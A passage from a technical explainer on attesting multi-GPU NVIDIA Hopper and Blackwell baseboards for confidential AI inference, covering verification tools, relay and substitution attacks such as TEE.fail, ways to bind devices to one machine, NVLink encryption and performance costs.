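The program also generated both nonces itself, inside the virtual machine. That is fine for an administrator at the server, but a remote model owner can't tell from the nonces how old the reports are, because the owner didn't choose the nonces and doesn't know when the program generated them.

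Version 2 of the program can avoid both problems because it lets the user supply a nonce. NVIDIA's guide shows a command that uses a single nonce with one file of GPU evidence and one file of switch evidence. An owner could therefore send one nonce to the server and require all twelve devices to sign it. Unlike in the sample run, all twelve reports would then come from the same request, and the owner would have its own proof that they are fresh.

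The table that each version prints at the end is only text on a screen, and a dishonest operator could type it, so an owner deciding whether to release a key needs the signed results.

### Local verification or NRAS

Both methods use the same device reports and the same NVIDIA certificates and manifests, but they differ in where the checking happens and who signs the result.

With local verification, the SDK checks the devices' reports inside the virtual machine. It still contacts NVIDIA to download the manifests and check whether any certificates have been revoked, but it doesn't send the reports there. Because the results come from the same machine the owner is trying to assess, a compromised virtual machine could skip the checks and claim that they all passed. A remote owner can therefore trust the results only if the CPU's evidence shows that the virtual machine is running an unaltered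 verifier.

With NRAS, NVIDIA's servers do the checking. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the claims describes a response with an overall token, which gives the result for the whole request, and a separate token for each device. The overall token includes a digest, or fingerprint, of each device's claims. If someone replaced GPU 3's claims with those of another GPU, the digest would no longer match. The owner can check NVIDIA's signature instead of trusting the virtual machine to compare the measurements correctly.

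Using NRAS requires the owner to trust NVIDIA to run the service properly, but a local verifier already requires trust in NVIDIA's certificates, firmware and manifests. The more realistic new risk is that someone breaks into NRAS or steals the key it uses to sign results. The owner also depends on the service being available, and NVIDIA can see which devices the owner is attesting and when.

There is a middle course, which is for the owner to run the verifier on its own computer. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to `nvattest` describes commands that make this possible:

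1. The owner generates a nonce and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. Software in the virtual machine runs `nvattest collect-evidence` with that nonce, once for the GPUs and once for the switches, and sends back the two files.
3. The owner gives the files and the nonce to its own copy of `nvattest`, which checks them using the local method.

The owner then relies on neither the virtual machine's verdict nor NRAS, but still has to compare the topology, using the PPCIE Verifier or a script that reads the PDIs. NVIDIA officially supports attestation for confidential computing only in a confidential virtual machine running Ubuntu 22.04 or 24.04, so an owner with this setup may not get much help if something goes wrong.

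The PPCIE Verifier can also read its evidence from files, and NVIDIA's description of the sequence includes no step to confirm that the files came from the GPUs about to be made ready. An administrator could presumably load evidence from one board and set the ready state on another. The owner's nonce would show that the evidence was recent but not which board it came from.

Companies that don't want their servers to contact NVIDIA directly can give the tools different addresses for the manifest and revocation services. Running a private copy of the manifests is fairly safe, because NVIDIA has signed them and the verifier would notice any changes. Copies of revocation answers are a bigger problem, because a stored answer can't contain the nonce the verifier has just sent, so it fails the freshness test. In February 2025 NVIDIA added an option to turn that test off, but an operator who uses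 it could keep accepting a device for some time after NVIDIA revoked its certificate.

Some owners will coordinate these checks through another company's service, such as Intel's Trust Authority. Intel says one request can include up to eight NVIDIA GPUs, using the NRAS format with an overall result and details for each device. That is enough for every GPU on a baseboard, but Intel describes the request as being for GPUs, so an owner should find out how the service handles the four switches before relying on it for a board in PPCIe mode.

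### The move to new tools in 2026

NVIDIA wrote its first tools for this job in Python. In August 2024, NRAS became able to attest several GPUs and several switches at once, initially as an early-access feature. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of the PPCIE Verifier that October, and in 2026 it replaced the verifier's underlying library with one written in C++.

NVIDIA's *Releases* notes for January 2026 introduce version 2.0.0 of the PPCIE Verifier, which works with the C++ SDK and `nvattest`. The verifier is still a Python program with the same package name, `nv-ppcie-verifier`, so an administrator who installed it in 2025 and never updated it will have an older version under that name.

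NVIDIA deprecated the Python SDK on March 15, 2026, and ended support on September 15, so it will not fix security flaws found since then. Support for version 1 of the PPCIE Verifier ended the same day. The old programs still work, but a verifier reads data that a hostile operator may have tampered with, so an unpatched flaw in how it reads that data could be serious. An owner who relies on someone else's server should ask which version it runs. NVIDIA's sample run still uses the old commands.

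The checks come in the same order in both versions, but several details are different:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local or remote | A separate choice for GPUs and switches | One choice for both |
| Evidence | Read from the devices | Read from the devices or from files |
| Policy | The PPCIE Verifier applies it | The SDK applies it |
| Underlying library | Python SDK | C++ SDK, through `nvattest` |

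The new SDK is for more than baseboards, and NVIDIA designed it so that other companies could build attestation into their own software. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the rebuilt tools lists better error handling and more secure signing of local results among the improvements. The signing matters mainly to owners who accept results from a local verifier, because a weak signature would let other software forge those results.

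Owners who have written their own policies may have to change them for the C++ SDK, which produces only version 3.0 of the claims. The Python SDK and NRAS can also produce older versions. In version 2.0, a single claim showed whether a device's certificate chain had passed every test. Version 3.0 replaces it with separate entries for the expiry date, the revocation status and so on, under a different name. A Rego rule that requires the old claim to be true fails when that claim is missing, so an outdated policy would reject even a good baseboard.

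## Do twelve valid reports prove one machine?

Twelve valid reports show that twelve genuine devices exist somewhere and that each was in an approved state when it signed, but not that the owner's model will run on those devices. A GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware, settings and connections, but as Goodin reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), nothing in it ties the GPU to a particular virtual machine.

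The owner lacks binding, which is evidence that the attested devices belong to the same machine and session. Without it, a dishonest operator can relay the owner's request to a genuine device elsewhere and return that device's report in place of one from the rented server. Unlike a replayed report, which is an old recording, a relayed report is fresh, correctly signed and accurate, but it describes the wrong device.

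### One borrowed report, or twelve

Suppose the owner rents board 1, which has GPUs 0 to 7 and switches A to D. The operator has loaded GPU 5 with old firmware that has a known flaw, which lets the operator read the GPU's memory. The owner's policy would reject GPU 5's report. But the operator also has board 2, an untouched baseboard with GPUs 8 to 15 and switches E to H. When the owner asks for evidence, the operator sends the request meant for GPU 5 to GPU 13 instead, and returns GPU 13's report with the other eleven reports from board 1.

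An operator could also put flawed firmware on every device on board 1 and get all twelve reports from board 2. Some checks that detect the single borrowed report don't detect this.

| Check | One report from board 2 | All twelve from board 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates, signatures and measurements | Misses it | Misses it |
| Number of devices | Misses it | Misses it |
| A nonce chosen by the owner | Misses it | Misses it |
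| Topology check | Catches it | Misses it |
| The driver's session with each GPU | Catches it if one key authenticates both session and report | The same |
| A processor quote that covers the GPU results | Catches it only if the virtual machine's software checked where the reports came from | The same |

The topology, session and quote checks all depend on honest software in the virtual machine, or on the owner repeating the comparison elsewhere.

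### The owner's nonce

When all twelve devices sign the same nonce, the nonce ties their reports to one request. The owner needs to trust only the devices' signing keys to rely on this link.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference design for running a model owner's software on somebody else's servers, uses the same nonce for the processor and the GPUs. The verifier issues the nonce, and software in the virtual machine uses it to collect the processor's evidence, the GPUs' evidence and measurements of the virtual machine. This prevents replay, but GPU 13 can sign the nonce as easily as GPU 5 can. A shared nonce therefore shows only that whoever answered could reach all of these devices while the request was open.

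The owner probably could not set a deadline short enough to rule out a relay. A message can cross a data center in well under a millisecond, while collecting and signing a set of reports is likely to take much longer and to vary from run to run. The delay added by a relay would therefore be hard to notice.

### The topology check

The topology check ties the GPUs to the switches, so it detects a single report borrowed from board 2. If all twelve reports come from board 2, however, the identifiers agree, because board 2 is a real baseboard. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that the reports come from one board, but not that it is the board the owner is renting.

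The check also assumes that the identifiers are reliable. A genuine GPU signs a list of the switches it detects, but NVIDIA's documentation doesn't explain how the GPU gets their identifiers or whether anything authenticates them. Suppose the operator alters switch C to give its neighbors switch G's identifier, then uses G's report from board 2. GPUs 0 to 7, though genuine, would then report a connection to G. The check should still fail, because the real G lists GPUs 8 to 15. To get past it, the operator would also have to falsify identifiers on board 2.

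That sounds difficult and would probably mean altering devices on both boards, but it shows why the comparison has to run in both directions. An owner who checked only that the GPUs' lists match the switches' identifiers would miss the altered switch.

### The encrypted session

The encrypted session between the driver and each GPU seems like the natural way to tie that GPU to a virtual machine. It may also tie the GPU's report to that virtual machine, depending on how the session starts.

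A Diffie-Hellman exchange doesn't by itself identify the device at the other end. The driver could have a valid session with GPU 5 while GPU 5's compromised firmware hands over a report that the operator got from GPU 13. The usual remedy is to have the device sign the exchange, which SPDM allows, and have the verifier check that the same key signed the report. GPU 5 doesn't have GPU 13's private key, so it couldn't sign the exchange with the key that signed GPU 13's report.

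Gu and colleagues found that the H100's GPU System Processor answers the driver's request for a session, while the evidence suggests that a separate part, the SEC2 controller, produces the attestation report. The driver's side is open source, but the GPU's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't fully check how the chip connects the session to the report, and an owner has to trust NVIDIA on this point.

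If the keys match, the session binds strongly. Eight sessions with one driver tie eight GPUs to one virtual machine. Borrowing the reports of a whole second board no longer works, because the driver would be sending its data to board 1 while the reports came from board 2.

The session also helps if a GPU is reset or replaced after attestation. Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host can detach a GPU, reattach it or reassign it to another virtual machine. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory, and a replacement GPU wouldn't have the old keys. In either case, the driver would have to start a new session, so the software could attest the GPU before sending it anything.

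The sessions tie each GPU to the virtual machine, but none of their keys protects traffic with a switch or another GPU. Only the topology check links the switches to the GPUs. A baseboard in PPCIe mode therefore needs both the sessions and the topology check.

### The processor's quote

A remote owner can't see the driver's sessions, but can see a quote, the signed evidence that the processor produces about the virtual machine. In Intel's TDX, the quote includes 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine can set to any value. Kostal and colleagues give a nonce, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data as examples.

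That is enough room to connect the GPU results to the virtual machine. An owner could combine the checks like this:

1. The owner sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
2. Software there collects all twelve reports through its own drivers, confirms that the GPU reports match the GPU sessions, and runs the topology check.
3. The software creates a temporary key pair. It hashes the nonce, the twelve results, the topology result and the public key together, and places the hash in the quote. A SHA-512 hash fills the 64 bytes exactly.
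4. The owner checks the processor's signature, confirms that the virtual machine is running an approved image, and recomputes the hash.
5. The owner encrypts the model's key to the temporary public key and sends it.

The quote then ties the device results to one virtual machine and to a key that only that virtual machine should have. To rely on the quote, the owner has to trust the processor, its signing key and the software that carried out step 2.

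The software matters because the processor doesn't examine the 64 bytes. A program could hash twelve reports it had received over the network, and the processor would still sign the quote. The hash is useful only if the owner knows that the approved image takes reports only from its own drivers. In NVIDIA's key-release design, the model provider builds and signs the image, so the provider can make sure of this. An owner who accepts the operator's image would have to inspect it or trust somebody who has.

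*C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, similarly puts GPU evidence in each server's combined report. Its verification service checks this evidence alongside the virtual machine's measurement.

Trusted I/O, a newer technology, would make the processor more directly responsible for the connection. According to Gu and colleagues, a trusted component on the processor's side verifies the device's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the device. Encryption on the PCIe link protects the traffic, and an accepted device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer.

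Trusted I/O would tie a GPU to a processor more firmly than the driver's session does, because the processor controls which devices can reach the memory. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 590 still list only the bounce-buffer method for Hopper and Blackwell. Trusted I/O applies to PCIe, so it wouldn't show which switches carry the GPUs' NVLink traffic.

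### What the combined results leave out

Several services and formats already combine results from multiple devices into one signed document. This saves the owner work, but a shared signature can make the devices look more closely connected than they are.

| | NRAS | Intel Trust Authority | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Not covered | Intel TDX | Intel TDX |
| GPUs | Several per request | Up to eight per request | One or more |
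| Switches | Covered | Not part of the GPU request | No section for them |
| Overall result | One for each request | NVIDIA's result for the GPUs, next to the TDX claims | One status for all components |
| Claim that the components belong together | None | None | Optional |

The digests in an NRAS token tie its findings to each other, but they don't prove that the hardware belongs to one machine. If the request included GPU 13's report, NRAS would check it, find it valid and include its digest.

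Intel's service also attests the processor. According to Intel (2026), its client software collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver. Intel checks the TDX quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then verifies the certificate on NVIDIA's response and includes that response in its own token. If NRAS is unavailable, the owner gets an error instead of a token. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead of NRAS, but this still needs NVIDIA's reference measurements and revocation records.

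Intel says that the GPU in this architecture can be "local or remote", as long as the GPU's driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A valid token therefore doesn't prove that the processor and the GPUs are in one server, and an owner who wants a single machine has to establish that separately.

Intel's sample token for Blackwell GPUs shows the same problem on a small scale. The claims for two GPUs contain the same nonce, and the overall result is true. The claims also include a unique identifier for each GPU, but none of the connection identifiers that a topology check needs. The owner can tell that both GPUs answered the same request, but not whether they share a board. Intel describes the overall result as the main field to check in a policy. That is sensible for deciding whether the submitted GPUs passed, but the result doesn't show where they are.

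The draft by Kostal and colleagues goes further than either service because binding is part of its purpose. Under its "all-or-nothing" approach, the owner releases a secret only after the verifier establishes that every component is trusted and bound to the others. The draft doesn't describe partly trusted machines.

The field for recording this is optional, though, and its definition doesn't specify what a verifier must test before entering "true". One verifier might require matching session keys and another might accept a shared nonce. In the draft's sample, the field is "true" for a processor, a virtual machine and one GPU, and the GPU's nonce differs from the nonce for the whole document. An owner who relies on the field should ask the verifier's operator what it means.

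The draft supplies the public key that verified each GPU's signature. Software in the virtual machine could compare that key with the one from its own session to detect a report from a different GPU.

The draft assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, so it is a poor fit for a baseboard in PPCIe mode. It also has no section for the switches.

The draft also assumes that the set of devices never changes after the virtual machine starts. Adding a GPU to a running machine would violate the trust model, so the system must block it. The result describes the devices only when they produced their evidence, and any change requires a new attestation of everything. The sample document is valid for eight hours. If the operator managed to swap a GPU in the first hour, an owner who checked only the document would not notice the swap for the next seven.

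### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the processor's side of confidential computing that used a borrowed GPU report in practice. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published the attack in October 2025. They placed a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic.

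The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used the resulting patterns to recover a key that Intel's processors use to certify their attestation evidence. The server was fully up to date by Intel's standards. The key let them sign quotes for virtual machines that had no protection.

That dealt with the processor's evidence, and they didn't need to break anything for the GPU's. They used valid NVIDIA evidence from a different computer "as if it were our own", and the software checking it accepted it. On their website, in a passage that Goodin quotes, the researchers write that "we don't even own a GPU to begin with". They tested the method on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a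 front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

The poster doesn't describe a test on a PPCIe baseboard, but having more devices wouldn't stop the same attack. An operator with a stolen Intel key could borrow all twelve reports from a genuine board, add the owner's nonce and sign a matching quote. The topology check would pass. The session check wouldn't help, because the forged quote would list the software that should perform it, but that software wouldn't be running.

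AMD processors have the same problem. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a signing key from software running in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. An attacker who could extract the temporary key in step 3 the same way could read the secret that the owner encrypts to it.

The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. But the researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and one version fits in a briefcase. The operator also doesn't have to attack the server that the owner is renting, because a key taken from one Intel machine can sign evidence for software running on another, including a machine with a different company's processor.

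The danger therefore depends a lot on the operator. An owner who rents from a large cloud company can rely on guards, locked cages and background checks, and an attacker would also have to redirect the owner's connection. The attack seems most serious in a marketplace where anybody can offer a GPU, because these protections may be absent and attestation is often the only reason to trust the seller.

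### How the chipmakers replied

None of the three companies offered a technical fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research didn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told Goodin that fully protecting memory would involve "significant trade-offs" in cost.

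NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, along with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to its GPUs. But the researchers also defeated TDX attestation. That leaves the physical controls, which the operator provides and the owner can't verify through attestation. Goodin also found that NVIDIA has claimed elsewhere that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

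A fix for existing processors looks unlikely. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to patch a processor already in use. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a later paper on defending against these attacks, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. An older form of Intel's technology for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write. But it covered much less memory, and Intel discontinued it partly because it slowed performance.

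### Finding out which machine answered

If the owner can't rely on the processor's signature alone, they could accept evidence only from particular machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of processors known to be in secure locations, so that a key stolen from any other processor would be useless. According to Goodin, the Secret Network, a blockchain service affected by these attacks, now admits only a curated list of machines and has stopped accepting new ones.

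The draft by Kostal and colleagues has a field that identifies the physical platform, which such a list could use. The owner would need to be sure that the identifier comes from Intel's certificate for the machine and not from a part of the evidence that a stolen key could sign.

NVIDIA's claims give every GPU and switch on the baseboard a unique identifier, so someone trustworthy could record all twelve when the server is installed. Reports from any other board would then fail, even if they passed every other test. This seems practical for a company that rents the same server for a year, but less so on a cloud that assigns a different server each morning. The operator would also have to update the list whenever it replaced a part.

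*TEE Anchor* proposes a related approach in which an organization endorses the machines it operates. The owner would then trust a named organization as well as a chip.

Knowing where the machine is would help too, because a server in a locked facility is harder to attack than one in somebody's basement. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't provide the machine's location. The paper's method uses measurements that any tenant can make without special hardware. It rejects a claimed location that doesn't fit the network evidence, which is easier than proving where a machine is.

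*Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead ties a confidential virtual machine to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with an identity that a data center can register. This is meant to show that the evidence from the virtual machine and the TPM comes from the same physical server. The owner has to trust the cloud company to register its TPMs honestly, but not to keep the virtual machine's contents private.

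A more direct test would use a secret that exists on only one machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) does this for two protected programs that are supposed to be on the same machine. One program receives the nonce and encrypts it with a key specific to that machine, and a separate attestation program includes the nonce in its evidence. The other protected program derives the key itself and tries to decrypt the nonce. If an attacker has relayed the request to another genuine machine, the two keys differ and decryption fails.

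A similar scheme on a baseboard would let the owner test directly whether twelve devices belong together. Each device would have to prove that it held a secret available only to chips on that board. NVIDIA describes no such shared secret for Hopper, where each GPU signs independently with its own identity key. Adding one would require a way to give the secret to a replacement GPU without letting the operator copy it to another board.

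NVIDIA's own engineers consider the problem unsolved. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026) gave a talk on extending attestation from single GPUs to whole racks. Their abstract lists "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks" among the standards and interoperability challenges they had encountered, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. They describe these as problems for the industry to solve together, which is reasonable, since one company makes the GPUs and switches, another often makes the processor, and a cloud company assembles and runs the server.

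## What changes on an eight-GPU Blackwell baseboard?

On a Blackwell baseboard, each GPU encrypts data before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU decrypts it. The switches carry only ciphertext, so neither a compromised switch nor someone tapping the wires can read the prompts and partial results. Hopper's switches carry this data in plaintext, so an owner has to verify them.

The encryption is practical because Blackwell doesn't use the GPU's copy engines for it. NVIDIA says in its reply to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that dedicated hardware in NVLink encrypts and decrypts at or near the speed of the link. Up to eight GPUs can join one confidential virtual machine this way, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Data travelling between the CPU and a GPU still goes through the bounce buffer, as it does on Hopper.

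### Sharing a board between customers

Encrypting NVLink lets customers share the switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on a server with eight B300s, a later Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software divided the board into partitions, groups of GPUs that can communicate with each other. A partition could have one, two, four or eight GPUs, and each took 10 to 20 seconds to set up or remove.

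Two virtual machines ran at the same time, each with only its own two GPUs visible. Inside one, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. With NVLink turned off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 megabytes per second, far too slow to split a model across the GPUs. Yin and Wang also started virtual machines with four GPUs but didn't run workloads on them, and a bug in Fabric Manager prevented them from testing all eight.

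Smaller groups could save the owner of the 397-billion-parameter model some money. The owner could rent four B200s and leave the other four to another customer, rather than rent the whole board as PPCIe requires.

### Who holds the NVLink keys?

Encryption protects the owner from the operator only if the operator can't get the keys, and NVIDIA has published very little about them. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur explains how the driver and a GPU agree on a secret, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have publicly explained how two GPUs do so. When a forum user said they couldn't find any documentation on NVLink encryption, NVIDIA replied only that a coming driver release would enable the encryption.

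Some of the missing details matter a great deal to an owner:

- Which component creates the keys and gives them to the GPUs.
- Whether each pair of GPUs has its own key or the whole group shares one.
- How a GPU confirms that the device at the other end is genuine and belongs to the same virtual machine.
- Whether the encryption also detects altered or repeated messages.
- When the keys change.

The driver already has an encrypted session with each GPU, so it could distribute NVLink keys through those sessions. Alternatively, the GPUs' firmware could negotiate keys directly. Either design could keep the keys away from the host. If Fabric Manager chose the keys while running on the host, the encryption would stop a person with a probe but not the operator. That design seems unlikely because it would defeat much of the purpose of encrypting NVLink, but outsiders can't rule it out.

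NVIDIA's patents don't settle the question. Gu and colleagues found them more detailed than the white papers but abstract enough to cover many designs. Most of the software involved is closed source.

The white paper's description of GPU encryption isn't good evidence about NVLink on Blackwell. It says that NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM, a cipher that detects tampering, on "all its ingress and egress paths", which taken literally would include NVLink. But the same passage covers Hopper, which sends plaintext over NVLink in PPCIe mode.

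### What a hostile switch could still do

On Hopper, Fabric Manager runs inside the confidential virtual machine. For Blackwell, Nertney's *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (2026) instructs the operator to install it on the host. Yin and Wang point out that the customer then can't verify the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the switches' routing tables, which determine where NVLink traffic goes.

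How much this matters depends on what the owner is worried about:

| What a hostile operator might try | What protects the owner |
|---|---|
| Read data inside a switch | Encryption, if the operator can't get the keys |
| Alter or repeat messages | Encryption, if it includes tamper and replay checks, which NVIDIA hasn't documented for NVLink |
| Send traffic to another customer's GPU | That GPU shouldn't have the key, but the data still fails to arrive |
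| Block or slow the links | Nothing; NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service |
| Study the size, timing and destination of messages | NVIDIA describes no protection |

The last of these, traffic analysis, could reveal something about how customers use a model. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, somebody watching the switches could see which GPUs receive more data for a particular prompt. Encrypting the data doesn't hide this pattern, although the pattern reveals much less than the prompt itself would.

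An owner who only needs to keep data secret therefore shouldn't need to attest the switches or Fabric Manager, provided the encryption works as NVIDIA describes. Verma and Drean consider it a security improvement that Blackwell no longer requires trust in the switches. An owner who also needs the links to work reliably has to trust the operator.

Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine that customers can attest, and signing the routing tables. Nertney's guide already allows Fabric Manager to run in a maintenance virtual machine or in the customer's own. The CPU's evidence could then cover Fabric Manager, but not the switch firmware.

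NVLink encryption also doesn't protect against the TEE.fail attack, whose forged processor quotes would let the operator read the weights without accessing NVLink.

### How to attest several Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one GPU as identical to Hopper's, with the same tools, steps and claims. With several GPUs, the verifier checks a report from each one. Nertney's guide and Intel's documentation together give this sequence:

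1. The operator starts Fabric Manager on the host and changes one of its partition settings from "greedy" to "symmetric", which Blackwell requires for confidential computing. The operator then turns on CC mode for each GPU. The switches don't need a mode change.
2. The operator assigns the GPUs, but not the switches, to the confidential virtual machine.
3. The driver starts an encrypted session with each GPU. An administrator has to keep the driver loaded, because the session keys disappear if it exits and the GPU won't start another session until it has been reset.
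4. Software in the virtual machine checks that NVLink is working, then collects a signed report and certificates from every GPU. Intel's software uses the same nonce for all of them.
5. A verifier checks the reports and returns an overall result, with separate findings for each GPU.
6. An administrator makes sure the GPUs are in the ready state. Nertney says a successful attestation sets it when the administrator runs the tool as root, but the newer SDK leaves it to the user.

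The differences from Hopper are mostly about the switches:

| | Hopper in PPCIe mode | Blackwell with several GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Devices in the virtual machine | Eight GPUs and four switches | Up to eight GPUs |
| Where Fabric Manager runs | In the virtual machine | Usually on the host |
| Reports to check | Twelve | One for each GPU |
| Layout check | Compares GPU and switch reports | No switch reports to compare |

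Other companies' tools follow the same pattern. Intel's request covers GPUs but not switches. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announced a library in October 2025 that collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but supports only one switch, the LS10 used on Hopper boards.

Fewer reports make the owner's job easier, but without switch reports the owner loses Hopper's topology check, which can expose a single borrowed report. The owner must then rely more on the driver's sessions with the GPUs.

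NVLink encryption might eventually provide a better test. Software could send a random number from one GPU to another over NVLink, then read it back through the second GPU's session with the driver. If the number arrived intact, the two GPUs would presumably have matching keys. How much this proved would depend on who issued the keys. NVIDIA doesn't describe any such test.

The owner also needs to know that encryption is on. Yin and Wang found that the driver in the virtual machine reports a multi-GPU mode called NVLE, short for NVLink encryption. Intel's sample claims contain no entry for this mode, so a remote owner would have to rely on approved software in the virtual machine to check the mode before requesting the model's key.

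### When it became available

NVIDIA described the eight-GPU mode before customers could use it. The white paper covering it came out in August 2025, but according to that month's release notes, NVIDIA's driver version 580 still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA called the limit temporary. By October 27, NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* (2025) included an entry for attesting several Blackwell GPUs.

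In the forum thread on NVLink encryption, one user had put eight GPUs in a confidential virtual machine and found that NVLink didn't appear. NVIDIA promised support in a later release, and a user then reported working eight-GPU B200 systems "with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption".

*NVIDIA B200*, a forum post with logs from February 2026, reports that in a virtual machine with eight GPUs, protected by Intel TDX, jobs ran on one GPU but failed immediately on more than one. The cause might have been a configuration error.

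Nertney's guide added Blackwell in January 2026. The April edition lists multi-GPU B200 configurations as supported on both AMD and Intel processors, but doesn't list the B300. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an article about performance, says both models support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. Readers can check a particular server against NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, boot firmware, driver and confidential-computing mode.

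Commercial services have started using the hardware too. Verda, a cloud company, offers confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, and ExpressVPN's chat service, ExpressAI, runs on it.

### How fast is it?

In its performance article, NVIDIA claims that inference with confidential computing runs at "up to 98%" of the speed of unprotected inference. NVIDIA tested the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on B300s with Intel TDX, using SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. It compared tokens generated per second with confidential computing on and off. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long.

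| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen results reach 98%, and the average loss is just under 4%, which is still small for the protection gained. NVIDIA doesn't say how many GPUs it used, but it almost certainly used at least two, because the weights take up about 397 gigabytes and Yin and Wang's B300s had about 287 gigabytes of memory each. NVIDIA also measured the time to the first token but left it out of the published table.

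Verma and Drean found much larger losses on eight B300s. They served a different model, Kimi K2.6, with a different program, vLLM. The delay between tokens rose by 118% with a single short request and by 49% with 32 long requests at once.

Software probably explains much of the gap. NVIDIA had adapted SGLang to confidential computing, while Verma and Drean used an unadapted version of vLLM. After each token, for example, the GPU sends its result to the CPU. Normally the CPU can prepare the next step while it waits, but in CC mode the copy can block it. NVIDIA's version of SGLang moves the waiting to a separate thread.

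NVIDIA also had to fix the automatic tuner that chooses the software's GPU routines. The tuner times several versions of a routine and keeps the fastest, but the usual timing functions don't work properly in CC mode, and the August 2025 release notes list them as unsupported. NVIDIA's fix reads a clock on the GPU instead.

Splitting a model across fewer GPUs helps as well. In Verma and Drean's tests with one request, Kimi kept 59% of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, the figures were 73% and 68%. When response time matters, Verma and Drean recommend running two copies on four GPUs each instead of one copy on eight. This only works if the model fits on four GPUs.

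Training Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s lost 21.0% of its throughput when updating all the weights, and 29.7% with LoRA. For inference on a busy server, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a 25% to 30% loss on Blackwell, compared with about 14% on Hopper. These figures come from software that NVIDIA hasn't adapted, so an owner using the patched SGLang can probably expect smaller losses.

NVLink encryption accounts for little of the difference between Hopper and Blackwell. Large transfers on Blackwell kept 89% of their normal bandwidth, only slightly less than on Hopper. The larger slowdown was in starting a piece of work on a GPU and waiting for it to finish, which took 3.9 times as long as usual on Blackwell, compared with 2.6 times on Hopper. Much of the extra delay appeared only when Blackwell was in its multi-GPU mode, and Verma and Drean couldn't explain why.

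### The missing multicast

Blackwell's encryption also has a drawback that faster encryption hardware can't remove. The switches can't add up encrypted partial results, so Blackwell turns off NVLink multicast in CC mode and the GPUs do the additions instead, as Verma and Drean report.

An often-repeated figure for the slowdown is 61%. It appears in gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an article labelled as AI-generated, which attributes it to a GitHub ticket that Verda filed and the research firm SemiAnalysis publicized. The test reportedly used the same Qwen3.5 model and serving program as NVIDIA's test. But the article doesn't link to the ticket, specify whether the 61% refers to throughput or delay, or give the number of GPUs, the number of requests or the driver version. The figure is best treated as an unconfirmed report of a serious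 slowdown.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have answered Verda publicly, and its performance article mentions neither Verda nor multicast. The closest thing to a reply is SGLang change 28251, which NVIDIA used in its own test. Verma and Drean explain that some fast routines, which combine several operations into one, wouldn't run without multicast, though most of their work doesn't need it. SGLang then fell back to slower, separate operations. NVIDIA's change lets a combined routine use ordinary shared GPU memory.

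If Verda ran its test before that change, much of the 61% may have come from the fallback rather than the missing multicast itself. The gentic.news article calls the slowdown a design choice that software can't fix. That seems too strong, since NVIDIA later reported losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on the same model.

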